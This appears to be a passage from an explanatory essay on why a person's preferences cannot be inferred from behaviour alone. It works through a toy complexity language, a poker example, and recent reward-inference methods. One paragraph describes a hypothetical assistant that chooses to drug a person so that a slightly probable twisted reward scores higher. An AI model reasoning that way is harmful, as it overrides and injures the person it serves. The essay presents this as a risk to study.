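Observing more of the diner's behaviour will not make the intended account the shorter one. Suppose y is her complete policy. The account on which she wants whatever she takes then needs only three tokens: "greedy", "match" and one that refers to y. The intended account must still specify her wants and biases, so it remains longer by about as much as before.

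Putting a library of psychology before the data would not help either. A predictor could use the library to forecast that a psychologist will call the cake a lapse. But the compatible pairs describe only the diner, and they all imply the same behavior, so the psychologist's remark doesn't change their odds.

Human judgements about bias can help when they are included in the background information y on which complexity is conditioned. If y lists which influences on a choice are biases and which are preferences, a program for the intended pair can look up these distinctions instead of encoding them itself. The degenerate pairs contain no such distinctions, so the list doesn't directly shorten their programs. The designer also has to assume that the judgements are right, because a program that swapped "bias" and "preference" throughout the list would have exactly the same information.

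Background knowledge helps much less in distinguishing an account from its flip. However long y is, a program can still negate both halves of a pair, so the intended pair can be simpler than its flip by at most the c bits that negation takes, the same limit as before.

### A token for human bias

To see how much a richer language could achieve, suppose Armstrong and Mindermann are right about complexity, so that in language A the diner's policy takes 400 bits and her intended pair takes 5,400. Suppose also that 5,280 of those 5,400 bits describe how human biases work in general, 80 specify how strongly she has each bias, and 40 describe what she wants.

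Now give language A one more four-bit token, "human", for the general model. It takes a list of settings and returns a planner.

| Account of the diner | Bits in A | Program with the new token | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 5,400 | human, settings, wants | 124 |
| Its flip | 5,408 | negate, human, settings, negate, wants | 132 |
| Wants whatever she takes | 408 | greedy, match, apply, intended pair | 136 |
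| Wants nothing, acts by rote | 408 | constant, apply, intended pair, zero | 136 |
| Wants to avoid whatever she takes | 416 | negate, greedy, negate, match, apply, intended pair | 144 |

The table assumes that these programs are the shortest. In the old language the intended account was almost 5,000 bits longer than its shortest rival, and in the new one it is shorter than all four rivals. The designer has made the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis true by adding a word to the language, since the shortest program for her policy now applies her planner to her wants.

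But the degenerate accounts have become much shorter too. Each can compute her policy from the intended pair and then discard the pair, which adds only a few tokens. A more accurate model of human bias would not increase the intended account's advantage, because the degenerate accounts could reuse that model too.

With these five accounts, an observer would still be 99.6% sure of the intended one, but a real search would include many more. There are 4,096 ways to put three tokens in front of the intended pair's program, and each resulting program has 1/4,096 of the original's weight. Most would not produce a compatible pair, but those that did would add to the total weight of the wrong accounts.

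Even a small remaining probability can do harm if an assistant is able to change the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can override someone's behaviour, for example with drugs. Let R be the person's ordinary reward function. Let R′ be a twisted one that agrees with R as long as the assistant leaves the person alone, but otherwise rewards whatever the drugged person pursues. If R′ has probability ε, the expected reward of drugging the person is

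ε × (value according to R′) + (1 − ε) × (value according to R).

Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 0.5 according to both R and R′. Giving the person a drug that makes them pursue something easy is worth 1 according to R′ and 0.499 according to R. With ε = 0.004, drugging is worth about 0.501, so the assistant chooses it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a low probability. The assistant can search for a drug that scores higher than leaving the person alone, so a lead of a few tokens gives little protection.

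### Which accounts to admit

A designer can go further and exclude some pairs. One commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed two conditions: the person's behaviour should obtain much more reward than random behaviour would, and the planner should be quick to compute. They noticed that a search under similar conditions tends to find simple goals that are useful for many purposes, instead of what the person ultimately wants. Another commenter objected that people may unknowingly be making a terrible future more likely. If so, an observer who assumed people do better than random would conclude that they want that future.

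The diner shows how easily such a condition can go wrong. She is tired on more than half of her evenings, and she chooses the cake whenever she is tired. On the intended account she wants fruit, so she gets what she wants less often than she would by tossing a coin, but on the flipped account she wants to avoid fruit, so she gets what she wants more often. The first condition would therefore reject the intended account and accept the flipped one. It would also accept the account on which she wants whatever she takes, because on that account she always gets what she wants.

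A different rule would admit only the planners that "human" returns for some list of settings. This excludes the flip and the degenerate accounts, as long as no settings describe a person who systematically pursues the opposite of their goals or ignores them altogether. If the settings are flexible enough to fit any behaviour to any goal, the original ambiguity remains.

The rule still allows the account in which the diner wants sweet food and takes fruit on rested evenings only because her doctor told her to. If the bias model uses ten fewer bits to specify that she gives in when tired than that she obeys her doctor against her own wishes, the intended account is about a thousand times as probable, other things being equal. That ten-bit difference would represent a claim about how people usually go wrong, which the designer could discuss with psychologists.

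### What Alice's program reveals

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, the poker player who may want either Bob's money or Bob himself. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the king of clubs and the king of hearts, which give her a full house. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting very confidently.

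Alice calls. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that would make her do so:

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| How it estimates her chance of winning | from her cards and the shared cards | from Bob's behaviour |
| When it calls | if the chance is above one half | if the chance is below one half |
| What it does in this hand | calls, expecting to win | calls, expecting to lose |

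Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who can read the program knows what she wants. An observer could use this evidence by considering only pairs whose planner works the same way as the program.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If someone renamed the variable for the chance of winning "x17", the observer would have to work out what it stood for from its role in the program. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of connecting symbols with their meanings, and note that in a person the symbols are somewhere in the brain.

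It is harder to use a program's internal workings to decide between an account and its flip. Suppose a neuroscientist found that the diner's brain computes a number for each dish and that the diner, when rested, picks the dish with the highest number. Someone would still have to decide whether the number measures how much she wants the dish or how much she wants to avoid it. A sensible answer might rely on pleasure, or on what she says when she has time to think, but either would be another normative assumption.

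### How recent methods break the tie

Practical methods have to break the tie somehow. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Both groups assume that people maximise expected reward, apart from random shocks.

The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The same trips would also fit drivers who prefer traffic jams but are very bad at finding them, an explanation that the assumption of rational choice excludes from the start. That assumption is probably safe for most journeys to work, but less so for a diner who gives in to temptation when she is tired.

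*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets the person's rationality vary but assumes a single reward function. A robot first collects demonstrations without guidance, then directs the demonstrator's attention to features of the task that those demonstrations left unclear and asks for more. The model uses separate rationality values for the two sets, so it treats any difference between them as a change in attention, not in what the person wants. The rationality values were tuned on simulated human feedback. A shared reward function doesn't exclude the flipped account, since one could reverse its sign along with those of the rationality values. Requiring the rationality values to be positive would exclude it.

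*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time, and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. Change over time is informative if the observer assumes that practice brings people closer to what they want. Without that assumption, the flipped account, in which practice takes people further from what they want, would fit the learning process equally well.

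*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The researchers train a neural network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without a model of how the demonstrator plans. Their main experiments with a simulated robot arm use 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with the correct reward.

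In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. The researchers trained a new policy on the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the initial distance to the goal it covered. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true rewards. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

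Another set of demonstrations resembles the sign flip. The arm consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme version was the mirror image of the goal. The method still produced nearly optimal policies when the errors were systematic enough to reverse, because the network learned from the labels what a movement in the wrong direction meant.

The method therefore relies on two assumptions: the labels are correct, and the people it later observes behave like those in the training data. Researchers know the true rewards in a simulator because they wrote them, but nobody has such labels for the diner. Schwarzer and colleagues call it an open problem to estimate them from people's stated preferences, facial expressions or occasional annotations. Hard tasks also need many labels. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations for each, the score for picking up and placing an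 object fell to 0.02.

Language models are another source of background knowledge, because they learn from a vast amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produce 20 hypotheses about what an agent likes to eat and estimate how likely the agent was to take each possible step under each hypothesis. They then used Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the steps the agent actually took.

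In the test, the agent could at first see only that a Chinese restaurant was open. It walked on until it could see a Japanese restaurant, then turned back and ate at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, this suggests that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave that hypothesis an average probability of 48.4% over ten runs. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. If the Japanese restaurant was open, the same walk is poor evidence of that preference, and the combined method gave the hypothesis 0.3%.

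Here the assumption that breaks the tie is in the hypotheses and the estimated likelihoods. The walk fits equally well with an agent that likes Japanese food least and always heads for what it likes least. Given the correct likelihoods and the same prior, this hypothesis would have the same posterior probability. The experiment shows that the method can apply an ordinary human understanding of behaviour more reliably than the language model does alone, but it doesn't test whether that understanding is right.

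*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) gives a language model a role much like the planner's. For each hypothesis about someone's goal and beliefs, a large model, which can have 405 billion parameters, estimates how likely the person's actions would be. A smaller model trained on such problems guides these estimates. The large model is rather like the "human" token, except that nobody has written down its assumptions about human bias.

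### Wrong assumptions and disputed ones

A mistaken normative assumption can be worse than admitting that several accounts fit equally well, because the observer may become very confident in the wrong one. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's 2022 result that an incorrect model of how people turn wants into behaviour almost always leads to incorrect reward functions. They also cite Hong and colleagues, who showed that in some settings a tiny error in such a model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. If the mistaken model still predicts the behaviour perfectly, more data will not reveal the error.

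Armstrong worries that adding enough information amounts to writing the intended account by hand, and that worry applies here too. A commenter argued that a few simple constraints might be enough. Armstrong replied that he would need to see them written out, and suspected they would get trickier as they became more explicit. The commenter then proposed scoring each pair against a list of labelled examples of what people do and don't do, but admitted it was unclear how to choose the negative examples.

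In the toy language, his worry seems only partly justified. Somebody does have to supply the 5,280-bit model of human bias, and in doing so decide what counts as a mistake. But the same model can be used for every diner. The observer still has to infer the other 120 bits for each person, and behaviour helps with this once the model restricts the possible planners. For a thousand diners, the designer would write 5,280 bits by hand and the observer would infer 120,000.

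It is less clear whose judgements the model should contain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture disagree too. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Other research found that the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values.

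An account of the diner's wants may therefore partly reflect the person who wrote it. Someone raised to consider it rude to refuse dessert might see choosing the fruit as the diner's lapse. Asking the diner would not fully resolve this, because she might call the cake a weakness in the morning and a well-earned treat in the evening, and the designer would have to decide which answer to believe.
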